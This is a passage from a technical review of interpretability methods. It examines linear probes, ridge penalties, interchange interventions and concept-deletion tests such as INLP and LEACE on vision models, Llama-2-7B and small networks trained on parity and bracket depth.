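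| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

The pretrained models fall between the two extremes of the simulation. Probes read the positions well, but the positions account for only 17 to 26 per cent of the variance. Probes on random features were not as accurate here, especially for the small animals. The larger DINOv3 models had a better forward fit than the small one, but the positions accounted for a smaller share of their variance, as one might expect if larger models represent more things.

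Kutluozen and colleagues consider transfer the strongest sign of learned structure, because trained models kept their advantage over random weights when the style changed. The table supports this for five of the six models, but CLIP with random weights transferred almost as well as trained CLIP. Even the successful transfers were poor. The correlation fell from about 0.95 within a style, which corresponds to a forward fit of 0.91, to 0.46 across styles. After the researchers rescaled the base DINOv3 model's transferred predictions to suit the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

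The paper's raw-pixel control also weakens the case that a high reverse fit reflects learning. On SVG-World images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a linear probe had a forward fit of 0.995 and a reverse fit of 0.17. That reverse fit is 42 per cent of the ceiling, a larger share than any model in the table achieved. The random transformers lost most of this structure, so scoring higher than they do does not show that pretraining created it.

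On simpler images, a random network could even have a better reverse fit than a trained one. For dSprites, a set of images of single shapes on a plain background, the base DINOv3 model had a reverse fit of 0.09, compared with 0.61 for its random counterpart, although DINOv3 had the better forward fit (0.42 compared with 0.16). The random network's activations varied mostly along one or two directions, and simple properties of the shape explained most of that variation.

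On CelebA, a collection of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the pretrained models reached 28 to 36 per cent of their ceilings, and the random models reached 7 to 11 per cent of theirs.

### A small share is not a mixed score

These measurements show how much of the representation the concept accounts for, which the earlier questions about probes did not cover. This is separate from whether the probe mixes the concept with something else. In the example with activations (z, d), the position accounts for only a tenth of the variance, yet the probe's score depends only on the position, and its direction is exactly the position's direction.

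A mixed score can also have a high reverse fit. Suppose a dog usually stands near a ball, so their positions have a correlation of 0.95, and a network represents only the ball's position. The reverse fit for the dog's position would be 0.95², or about 0.90, but the probe would follow the ball whenever the two separated. SVG-World avoids this confound by sampling the positions independently, so it cannot show how the probes would behave if the positions were correlated.

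Of the three tests, transfer provides the most evidence about mixing. A probe that predicts position in one style but not in another must rely on signals that track position only in the first style. The reverse fit and spectral concentration provide little evidence about mixing, and none of the tests shows whether a network uses the direction. Kutluozen and colleagues expect interventions along directions that fail their tests to work on familiar data and degrade on new combinations, but they did not test this.

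A concept can also matter to the network while explaining only a small share of the variance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to report two features of its input perfectly. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four inputs was odd. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent, even though the network needed both equally. This was partly because the network learned the easy feature first.

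Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures give too little weight to concepts in low-variance directions. The measures also give low scores to concepts that a network represents faithfully along a curve. Suppose a network represents only an angle θ, as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. If all angles are equally common and the researcher records θ as a number from −π to π, the forward fit is 0.61 and the reverse fit is 0.30. Recording the angle as its sine and cosine raises both to 1. On 3D Shapes, another set of simple images, the base DINOv3 model had a much lower reverse fit than its random counterpart when the researchers recorded cyclic properties as sines and cosines, but a slightly higher one when they used plain numbers.

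A linear probe can also miss a concept that is linearly represented. This can happen under superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by having only a few active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recovering a million possible concepts, with 100 active at a time, takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. Probe accuracy alone therefore cannot rule out a linear representation or establish a linear world model.

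How much a probe mixes concepts depends more on the angles between them than on their sizes. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) studied when linear probes trained on some combinations of concepts work on all combinations. They proved that if probes must do this, and must also make the same predictions whichever valid set of combinations they are trained on, then each concept must add its own part to the activation, in a direction orthogonal to the others. CLIP, DINO and similar models met these conditions only partly, and models that came closer tended to do better on new combinations. Orthogonal directions would also remove the tilt in the tense example.

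## Birth years in a language model, and the effect of regularisation

A linear probe can predict a quantity almost perfectly along a direction that has no effect on the network's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found this with least-squares probes for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B and for hidden probabilities in a small transformer. A ridge penalty made the probes less accurate on the data they were fitted to, but at the right strength it turned them towards directions that do change the output.

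### The weight on each principal component

Let fⱼ be the target for example j, such as a birth year, and let zᵢⱼ be that example's coordinate along the i-th principal component of the activations. With everything centred on zero, a ridge probe minimises:

Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated. When we expand the square, every term with two different weights therefore sums to zero over the examples, and we can find each weight separately. For a single component, the objective is Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw². Setting its derivative to zero gives:

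w = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ / (Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, the covariance is between the component and the target, and the variance is that of the component. Without a penalty, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, so a tiny covariance can produce a large weight if the component barely varies.

In a sample, the covariance between the target and a component unrelated to it is almost never exactly zero. It is typically about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, dividing by the variance σᵥ² gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows without limit as σᵥ shrinks. With a penalty, the divisor is at least λ/n, so the typical weight is at most σᵥσ_f√n/λ, which shrinks along with σᵥ.

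Statisticians have long known about this instability and use ridge penalties mainly to improve predictions on new data. Emneby and colleagues were concerned with the probe's direction instead. Haufe and colleagues had shown that a classifier can give a large weight to a channel with no signal, but they could not check the weights by intervening on the brain.

### An example with two directions

Suppose a network's activations have two uncorrelated coordinates and its output depends only on the first. A researcher fits a probe to 10,000 examples of a target with variance 1. The second coordinate is unrelated to the target but has a typical chance covariance with it in the sample.

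| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1.6 | 0.0001 |
| Weight with no penalty | 0.4 | 1 |
| Weight with λ = 100 | 0.399 | 0.0099 |

The probe direction lies 68 degrees from the direction the network uses without a penalty, and 1.4 degrees from it with λ = 100. The two probes still give nearly identical scores because the second coordinate varies so little. Even with a weight of 1, it moves the score by about 0.01, while the first coordinate moves it by about 0.8. The unpenalised probe's score therefore depends almost entirely on the first coordinate, even though its direction is heavily mixed with the second.

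A real network has thousands of components. With 100 quiet coordinates like the second one, the unpenalised probe would lie 88 degrees from the direction the network uses, but the variance it explains in the sample would rise only from 64 to 65 per cent.

### Swapping values between runs

To find out whether a network uses a direction, Emneby and colleagues used interchange interventions. These involve two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on both, replaces part of the base's activation with the corresponding part of the source's, and lets the base run continue. For a single direction v of length 1, the change to the base's activation is:

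Δa = (v·a_source − v·a_base) v

After the swap, the base has the source's value along v and is unchanged in all directions orthogonal to v. If v carries birth year, the network should now give the source person's birth year when asked about the base person.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the first coordinate is −2 for the base and 2 for the source, and the second is the same for both. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction moves the first coordinate almost all the way to 2. Swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction moves it only 14 per cent of the way, and with 100 quiet coordinates it moves less than 0.2 per cent of the way.

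Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to make such swaps succeed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher specifies what the output should be after each swap, and gradient descent adjusts the direction, or a rotation that defines several directions, until the outputs match as closely as possible. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and never trains the direction to predict the concept from the activations.

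Geiger and colleagues illustrated the method with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The network rotates its two inputs (each 0 or 1) by 20 degrees, adds the results and answers "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. If the base has p = 0 and q = 1 and the source has both equal to 1, giving the base the source's value of p should change the answer to "true". Replacing the first neuron's value with the source's gives a sum of 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Replacing the value along the direction that encodes p, found by undoing the rotation, gives 1.88 and the right answer.

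The researcher must choose how many dimensions DAS swaps, but an extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too. Emneby and colleagues used one dimension for birth years and two for the toy transformer.

### A toy transformer with known beliefs

The toy transformer predicts sequences from a hidden Markov model called Mess3. Mess3 has three hidden states and emits one of three tokens at each step. It stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time, and each state has a different main token, which it emits 85 per cent of the time. An ideal predictor cannot see the state, so it keeps a probability for each one. These three probabilities, called its belief, determine the best prediction of the next token. After a single A, for example, the state that most often emits A has a probability of 85 per cent, and the next token will be another A about 67 per cent of the time.

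In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer on such sequences and fitted a least-squares probe from its 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs. The possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the probe reproduced that pattern closely. The probe failed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, so the pattern did not come from the fitting procedure alone. They did not test whether changing the activations along the probe's directions changed the transformer's predictions.

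Emneby and colleagues ran this test on the same network, using all 9,840 sequences of one to eight tokens and weighting each by its probability. The three probabilities add up to 1, so the probe defines a plane instead of a single direction. To move the belief to a chosen target, they made the smallest change to the activation that shifted the probe's reading by the required amount. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the network's prediction after this change and the correct prediction for the target belief. The probe loss is the mean squared error of the probe's own predictions.

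### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

For the language model, Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", about people born between 1900 and 1999. The next digit gives the decade, so they averaged the ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade between 0 and 9. They fitted the probes to 4,096-dimensional activations at layer 8, on the last token of the name, and tested them by swapping values between people. Intervention loss here is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source person's true decade.

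The setting comes from *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), which had already changed the birth years that models state by moving activations along single directions. In Llama 2 13B, the stated birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper moved from 1902 to 1929, then 1932, then 1941 as the shift in activations grew. Llama models can therefore have usable birth-year directions, so if moving activations along a probe's direction doesn't change the answer, the probe has probably missed them.

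Emneby and colleagues fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties and selected the one with the lowest intervention loss.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
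| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The angle for the toy transformer is the larger of the two angles between the planes. The probe loss for DAS comes from a linear readout fitted to the directions DAS found.

The least-squares probes had the lowest probe loss on both networks, but intervening along their directions did almost nothing. On Llama, their intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved this loss and came close to DAS, although its weights were fitted only to predict birth years. Emneby and colleagues used interventions only to choose among a dozen or so penalties, so they could only have selected a good direction if one of the fitted probes already had it.

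On Llama, the birth years are scaled to a variance of 1, so the probe losses correspond to an R² of 0.93 for least squares, 0.75 for ridge and 0.31 for DAS. The DAS direction, which changes the answer best, therefore predicts the birth year poorly. This is again the difference between filters and patterns, now measured by the network's behaviour.

The swaps copy only values that the source person's activation has along the direction. This reduces the risk of misleading results from activations that never occur naturally, but it also makes swaps small along directions where activations vary little. Based on the variances in the table, a typical swap along the least-squares direction moves Llama's activation about 20 times less than one along the DAS direction. The test therefore shows that the network doesn't use the variation that normally occurs along the least-squares direction, but a much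 larger push could still have an effect.

### When held-out accuracy gives no warning

Emneby and colleagues also refitted the probes on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Network | Method | Held-out probe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.38 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.28 |
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.00043 |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0049 |

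On Llama, held-out accuracy showed that the least-squares probe was bad. Its loss was 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's loss was nearly the same on both. The least-squares probe's gap looks like ordinary overfitting. With 4,096 weights and 6,400 training examples, standard theory predicts a held-out loss about 7.7 times the training loss, and the measured ratio was 7.6.

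On the toy transformer, the least-squares probe still predicted held-out beliefs about eleven times better than the ridge probe, but intervening with it still had almost no effect. Choosing the penalty by held-out accuracy would therefore have selected the wrong probe.

Sampling noise cannot explain the toy result, because the main analysis covers every possible sequence up to eight tokens. Emneby and colleagues leave open why the quiet directions covary with the beliefs. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ holds 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. Its variation may be little more than rounding error, because the activations come from a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of each activation's coordinates, which should leave one direction constant. However, rounding error would not improve predictions on held-out sequences, so other quiet directions probably carry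 real information about the beliefs that the network doesn't use for its output.

On Llama, the evidence fits sampling noise better. When the researchers found the principal components with half of the people and measured covariances on the other half, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero for 3,976 of the 4,096 components. More data would reduce the weight on such components but would not remove the tilt that Haufe and colleagues described, which exists even when we know every covariance exactly.

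Components that have no effect individually could still have one in combination. To check this, Emneby and colleagues restricted DAS to the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights on Llama, and to the top seven on the toy transformer. They found no direction with a noticeable effect in either model. The check is much more complete for the toy transformer, because the seven components accounted for over 99.9 per cent of its probe's squared weight, while the 100 accounted for only 35 per cent of the Llama probe's.

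### Too much penalty

On both networks, increasing the penalty λ lowered the intervention loss only up to a point. On Llama, the probe direction turned steadily towards the DAS direction as λ grew, then turned away. On the toy transformer, the loss eventually rose again, but the angle between the probe and DAS directions did not.

The weight formula suggests why. When λ is very large, the variance in the divisor hardly matters, so each weight is nearly proportional to the component's covariance with the target. This favours components that vary a lot, even if only weakly related to the target. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the earlier example, with a variance of 10,000 and a correlation of 0.05 with the target. Its covariance with the target is 5, compared with 1.6 for the coordinate the network uses. With λ = 100, its weight is a negligible 0.0005, but with an extremely large λ the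 probe would point 72 degrees away from the right direction.

Llama has a component like this. Its top principal component has a variance of 25,570, so with 8,000 people, chance alone would typically give it a covariance of about 1.8 with the scaled birth year. A direction with the best ridge probe's variance of 3.8 could not have a covariance above 2, even if it predicted birth year perfectly. The selected penalty avoids both problems by adding λ/n = 1.25 to every variance, which is enough to suppress components with very low variance but makes almost no difference to the top one. The resulting probe makes little use of the top component, so the ridge penalty did not succeed simply by favouring high variance.

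### Choosing the penalty by accuracy

Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, also tuned the penalty of a linear probe, but they used logistic regression and chose the penalty with the highest accuracy on validation data. They tested the method on six language models and six datasets, including film reviews, sarcasm and hate speech. Averaged over layers, its accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than that of logistic regression with a fixed small penalty, and 7.2 points higher than that of the difference of means. Its directions also changed less than those of the fixed-penalty probe when the researchers dropped a random fifth of the data, with a typical similarity between repeated fits of 0.90 compared with 0.81. The difference of means was more stable than either.

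Gao and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate for steering, but they measured success by the probe's own output. Adding α times the probe direction to an activation always raises the probe's score by α‖w‖, so any probe can reach any target, even a probe whose direction has no effect on the network. They also had a language model judge the text generated from 100 neutral film prompts. RAPTOR controlled sentiment better than a competing method in this test, but the comparison does not show whether the penalty that gives the most accurate probe is also the best one for steering.

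Accuracy may also differ little between penalties. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that the AUROC of a probe for hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up) varied by at most 0.8 per cent across a 10,000-fold range of penalties. The paper concludes that finding the direction does not require careful tuning of the penalty. That follows for detection, but Emneby and colleagues' results show why it might not for interventions.

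Emneby and colleagues' theory covers only regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes are logistic classifiers. Two other papers suggest that the problem extends to classification. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared directions for 29 grammatical tasks by swapping the value along each direction between sentences such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". It measured how far each swap moved the log-odds towards the verb that fits the sentence the value came from. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the average effect was 9.95 for DAS, 3.42 for logistic probes and 2.91 for the difference of means. It was only 0.27 for linear discriminant analysis, which gives the least-squares direction for two classes, and 0.01 for a random direction.

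Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied the direction continuously from a covariance-adjusted classifier to the difference of means, much as a ridge penalty does. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was.

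### Training directions on interventions

Researchers with the data to choose a penalty by intervention loss could also train a direction on that loss. Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tried this for gender in the language model GPT-J with a method called Causal Direction Extraction. It takes pairs of sentences such as "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is", and finds the direction along which a swap best reproduces the other sentence's predictions. Ordinary probes did badly at this, while the trained direction worked on harder sentences and even on French ones. Fabien later became less enthusiastic because the method worked much worse on automatically edited web text, and deleting the direction did not consistently reduce gender bias on benchmarks.

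Training on the output also makes it easier to find a direction that produces the desired result without representing the concept. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not manipulate small random networks, but could partly manipulate those with a hidden layer much larger than the input. Arora and colleagues tested for this by training DAS to make the models produce arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", instead of the grammatical ones. After they subtracted the effect on this control task, DAS scored 2.48 in the largest model, compared with 3.79 for logistic probes. The DAS direction therefore isn't necessarily the concept's true direction, though a small angle between it and a probe's direction is still useful evidence about the probe.

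In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) combined the two approaches. They used the network's gradients to find the 128 directions to which its output is most sensitive, then trained logistic probes using only those directions. Across 50 concepts, the median improvement in steering ranged from 17 per cent in Llama to 118 per cent in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. This supports the idea that ordinary probes put weight on directions the network hardly uses.

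### Partial control and side effects

Even the best directions for birth year gave only partial control. On Llama, the typical error (the square root of the intervention loss) fell from 3.7 decades without intervention to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. One reason may be that no single direction works well in every context. Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting a concept separately in different contexts. In most of their models, the directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

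Emneby and colleagues tested only one language model and one property. Their recommended way of choosing the penalty also requires knowing the right output after each intervention. That output is known when the property is a person's birth year, but it is harder to say exactly how a model's next word should change if a sentence becomes slightly more sarcastic.

Intervention loss also doesn't measure effects on other outputs. A direction that raised every number in the model's answers could move birth years correctly without being specific to them. Heinzerling and Inui found signs of this in Llama-2-7B. When they moved activations along a direction for one numeric property, the correlation between the size of the change and the model's answer averaged 0.65 for that property and 0.53 for other properties. Some of the effect on other properties reflects real relationships, since people born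 later usually die later too. But they suggest that different properties may also share directions for small and large numbers, in which case a direction could pass the birth-year test and still mix birth year with numerical size.

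## Bracket depth and parity, and what deleting a direction proves

Researchers often test whether a network uses what a probe has found by deleting the probe's direction and measuring the network's performance. They take a large drop as a sign that the network needed the concept, and no drop as a sign that it did not. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested networks that count brackets and track parity, and found that the concept usually remains after the deletion, which undermines both conclusions.

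### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed deletion into a systematic test in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP, which repeatedly fits a probe and deletes the direction it finds, to remove grammatical properties from BERT's last layer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

They added two controls. In one, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the other, they gave BERT back the true value of the property as an extra vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the original drop.

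BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion | After random deletion | With the property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% | 74% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% | 93% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% | 97% |

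A probe could detect where phrases end, but deleting that information did no harm. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by deleting the property.

The first row also shows a weakness of the random control. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves little information of any kind. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment, and INLP had to delete 765 directions to remove information about the 45 tags. BERT then predicted 15 per cent of words correctly, compared with 5 per cent after random deletion. Random deletion also did more damage in the test of grammatical role, so by the test's criterion there was no evidence that BERT used either the tags or grammatical role.

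Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried LEACE and mean projection, which deletes one difference of means for each class. Both methods delete at most 45 directions here. BERT predicted 87 per cent of words correctly after LEACE deleted grammatical role, 71 per cent after it deleted the 45 tags and 90 per cent after it deleted the 12 tags. Accuracy after random deletion was about 94 per cent. Giving the property back raised accuracy to about 97 per cent in all three cases.

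Part of the damage may come from deleting information about the specific word along with its category. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and deleted the 12 tags, accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". English has so few determiners that knowing the category nearly identifies the word, so it is hard to delete the category without also deleting the word.

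### Fitting a new probe after the deletion

Jiang trained networks on three tasks that require an answer at every position in a sequence:

- **Parity:** whether the number of ones so far is odd. For 1, 0, 1, 1 the answers are odd, odd, even, odd.
- **Bracket depth:** how many brackets are still open, up to ten. For "([](" the answers are 1, 2, 1, 2.
- **Permutations:** the order of three objects after all the rearrangements so far, with six possible answers.

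The networks were transformers and four recurrent designs (LSTM, GRU, and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2), which update a memory at each step. Each network had four layers and 128-dimensional activations, and Jiang trained four copies for each task. Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained language models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M.

In the refit test, the researcher deletes a probe's direction, then fits a new probe to the altered activations. If the deletion removed the concept, the new probe should fail. For bracket depth in the first layer of the transformer, probe accuracy was 100 per cent both before the deletion and after refitting. For parity in the last layer of Mamba, it was 98.7 per cent before and 98.8 per cent after. In 58 of the 60 small networks, accuracy changed by less than about two points. The other two were Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one of them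 lost much accuracy.

The theorem behind LEACE explains why deleting a probe's direction so often fails to remove the concept. For two classes, deleting one direction stops linear probes from detecting the concept only if that direction is the difference between the class means, and most probes' directions differ from it. How well a new probe does after the deletion then depends on how redundantly the network encodes the concept.

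### A label written twice

Jiang illustrates redundancy with an activation that contains the same label twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting it leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second, even though the same information is available in both cases.

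With two exact copies, most training methods would weight both equally, and deleting that direction would erase the label. Redundancy survives more easily when the copies are noisy. Let y be 1 or −1, and suppose the coordinates have independent noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The best probe weights each copy by one over its noise variance, which gives the direction (9, 1). After its deletion, only the direction (1, −9) remains. The label moves the activation's dot product with (1, −9) by 8 either way, and the noise there has a standard deviation of:

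√(0.1² + 9² × 0.3²) = 2.70

A new probe is therefore right 99.8 per cent of the time. But the average activation has moved from (y, y) to about (−0.10y, 0.88y). A network would now almost always be wrong if it took its answer from the sign of the first coordinate, and almost always right if it used the sign of the second.

Jiang concludes that neither a large nor a small drop shows whether the network needed the concept. This is convincing for small drops, because the network may be using another copy, but a large drop is more informative than Jiang allows. A new probe can be trained to read the other copy, whereas the network's later layers are fixed. If the network fails, it depended on the deleted direction or on something the deletion disturbed. The failure is therefore evidence about whether the network uses the direction, but it does not show that the network needs the concept in every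 form.

Jiang saw both patterns. Deleting one direction cost the small networks close to a third of their accuracy on brackets, but at most 4.9 per cent on parity and permutations, according to the main results. (An appendix lists larger drops on parity, 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer.)

Language models also encode gender redundantly. Belrose and colleagues could still predict gender after INLP had removed 100 directions from BERT. Deleting the direction used by a nearly perfect gender classifier can leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged.

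The layer where a probe is most accurate is also a poor guide to where deleting its direction lowers performance most. On brackets, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate in the last layer, at 99.0 per cent, but deleting its direction there lowered the network's performance by only 0.7 per cent. The same deletion four layers earlier lowered it by 46 per cent.

### Deleting until no probe works

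To remove the concept more thoroughly, Jiang used INLP until a new probe did no better than chance, or until it had deleted 100 directions in a small network or 256 in a pretrained one. Jiang then deleted all these directions while the network ran, and compared the damage with that from a random subspace of the same size. The relative loss is:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

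A loss of 1 means that the network is reduced to guessing.

| Task | Network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative loss | Loss from random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | small transformer | 96 | 66% (50%) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity | small Mamba | 72 | 51% (50%) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Permutations | small transformer | 96 | 19% (17%) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets | small transformer | 100 | 31% (9%) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
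| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 54% (50%) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 64% (50%) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 256 | 42% (9%) | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 256 | 49% (9%) | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On parity, the two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their performance, compared with less than 3 per cent after random deletion. Deleting a single direction had reduced Pythia's performance by at most 3.6 per cent and Mamba's by almost nothing, so a researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that neither model used parity.

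On brackets, the comparison is less clear because deleting so many random directions is itself harmful. In the small transformer, deleting 32 directions gives a clearer comparison, with a loss of 0.83 for the probe's directions and 0.04 for random ones.

The deletion was also incomplete in most of the pretrained models. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds. The losses varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity.

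In one small Mamba network, deleting 23 directions from the last layer reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4 per cent, but the network lost no accuracy. The network may still have been able to use parity information that newly trained probes could not find. As in the example of surgeons and nurses, a probe trained with logistic loss can miss a linear rule that still predicts the label, and the network's output layer may contain such a rule. Normalisation before the output could also make parity available nonlinearly.

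### What random subspaces control for

Kumar and colleagues had raised a different objection to amnesic probing, that INLP also removes main-task features correlated with the concept. Comparing INLP with random subspaces does not solve this problem, because it controls only for the number of deleted directions, not for which features are removed with them.

In the surgeons-and-nurses example, INLP deletes gender in its first step and profession in its second. Suppose the activation has 100 dimensions and the network uses only profession. INLP would then reduce the network to guessing. Deleting two random directions would remove on average only 2 per cent of the squared length of the profession direction, because a random k-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space contains on average k/n of any direction's squared length. The test would therefore show a large loss from what was meant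 to be the deletion of gender and almost none from random deletion, which would wrongly suggest that the network needed gender.

This mistake could not occur in Jiang's experiments, because the concept was always the answer the network had to give, so the network had to represent it somehow. The probes for parity were also in or near the last layer, where the network's own output layer is nearly a linear probe. If no linear probe can find the answer there, the output layer will usually fail too. Jiang's results therefore show that the test can detect a concept the network needs, but not whether it would wrongly report that a network uses a concept it ignores. Checking that would require a network like Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers.

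Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted property back, but this only partly addresses the problem. If INLP had deleted both features in the example, a retrained output layer that was given gender could identify profession 80 per cent of the time. We could tell from the missing 20 per cent that INLP had removed something else. But if gender and profession agreed for 95 per cent of people, accuracy would recover to 95 per cent and the damage would be easy to miss. LEACE deletes fewer directions than INLP, but it too removes the part of profession correlated with gender. Elazar and colleagues warned that INLP may delete correlated features and urged caution about causal conclusions.

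### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed measuring directly what an intervention does to the activations. An intervention is complete if it fully changes or removes the intended concept, and selective if it leaves other concepts alone. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.)

Both scores come from separate validation probes, which estimate the probability of each value of a concept. Suppose a concept has two values, and let p be the probability the validation probe gives to one of them after the intervention.

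- **Completeness of a replacement:** p for the new value, which should be 1.
- **Completeness of a deletion:** 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is 1 when the probe is undecided.
- **Selectivity:** 1 − |q_after − q_before| / m, where q is the probability of a value of some other concept and m is the largest change possible.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an intervention that does nothing scores badly despite its perfect selectivity.

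Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", in which the verb must agree with "boy". They tried to change or delete the subject's number (singular or plural) without affecting the other noun's. The two nouns' numbers are often correlated in real text, so the researchers balanced them in the validation probes' training data. The table gives results for the last layer.

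| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | deletes the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | deletes the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | replaces the number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replaces it, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but moves each activation across their boundaries instead of onto them. It disrupted BERT's choice of verb the most, making that choice wrong in nearly every sentence at most settings. Nonlinear replacements were more reliable in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers.

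Deletion could have scored low on completeness even if it removed the concept. If a validation probe gave "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence after a deletion, its output would carry no information about number, yet the deletion would score only 0.2. Canby and colleagues offer a related explanation. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a normal sentence, but no English noun lacks number, so deletion creates activations unlike any the validation probe was trained on.

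Selectivity also covers only the other concepts that the researcher chooses to measure. Canby and colleagues measured only one, so damage to anything else would not lower the score. Still, their method can test for a specific correlated feature, which random subspaces cannot do.

### Changing the output through an unused pathway

Replacing a value can also mislead, because the swap can produce the right output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, so x reaches the output through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

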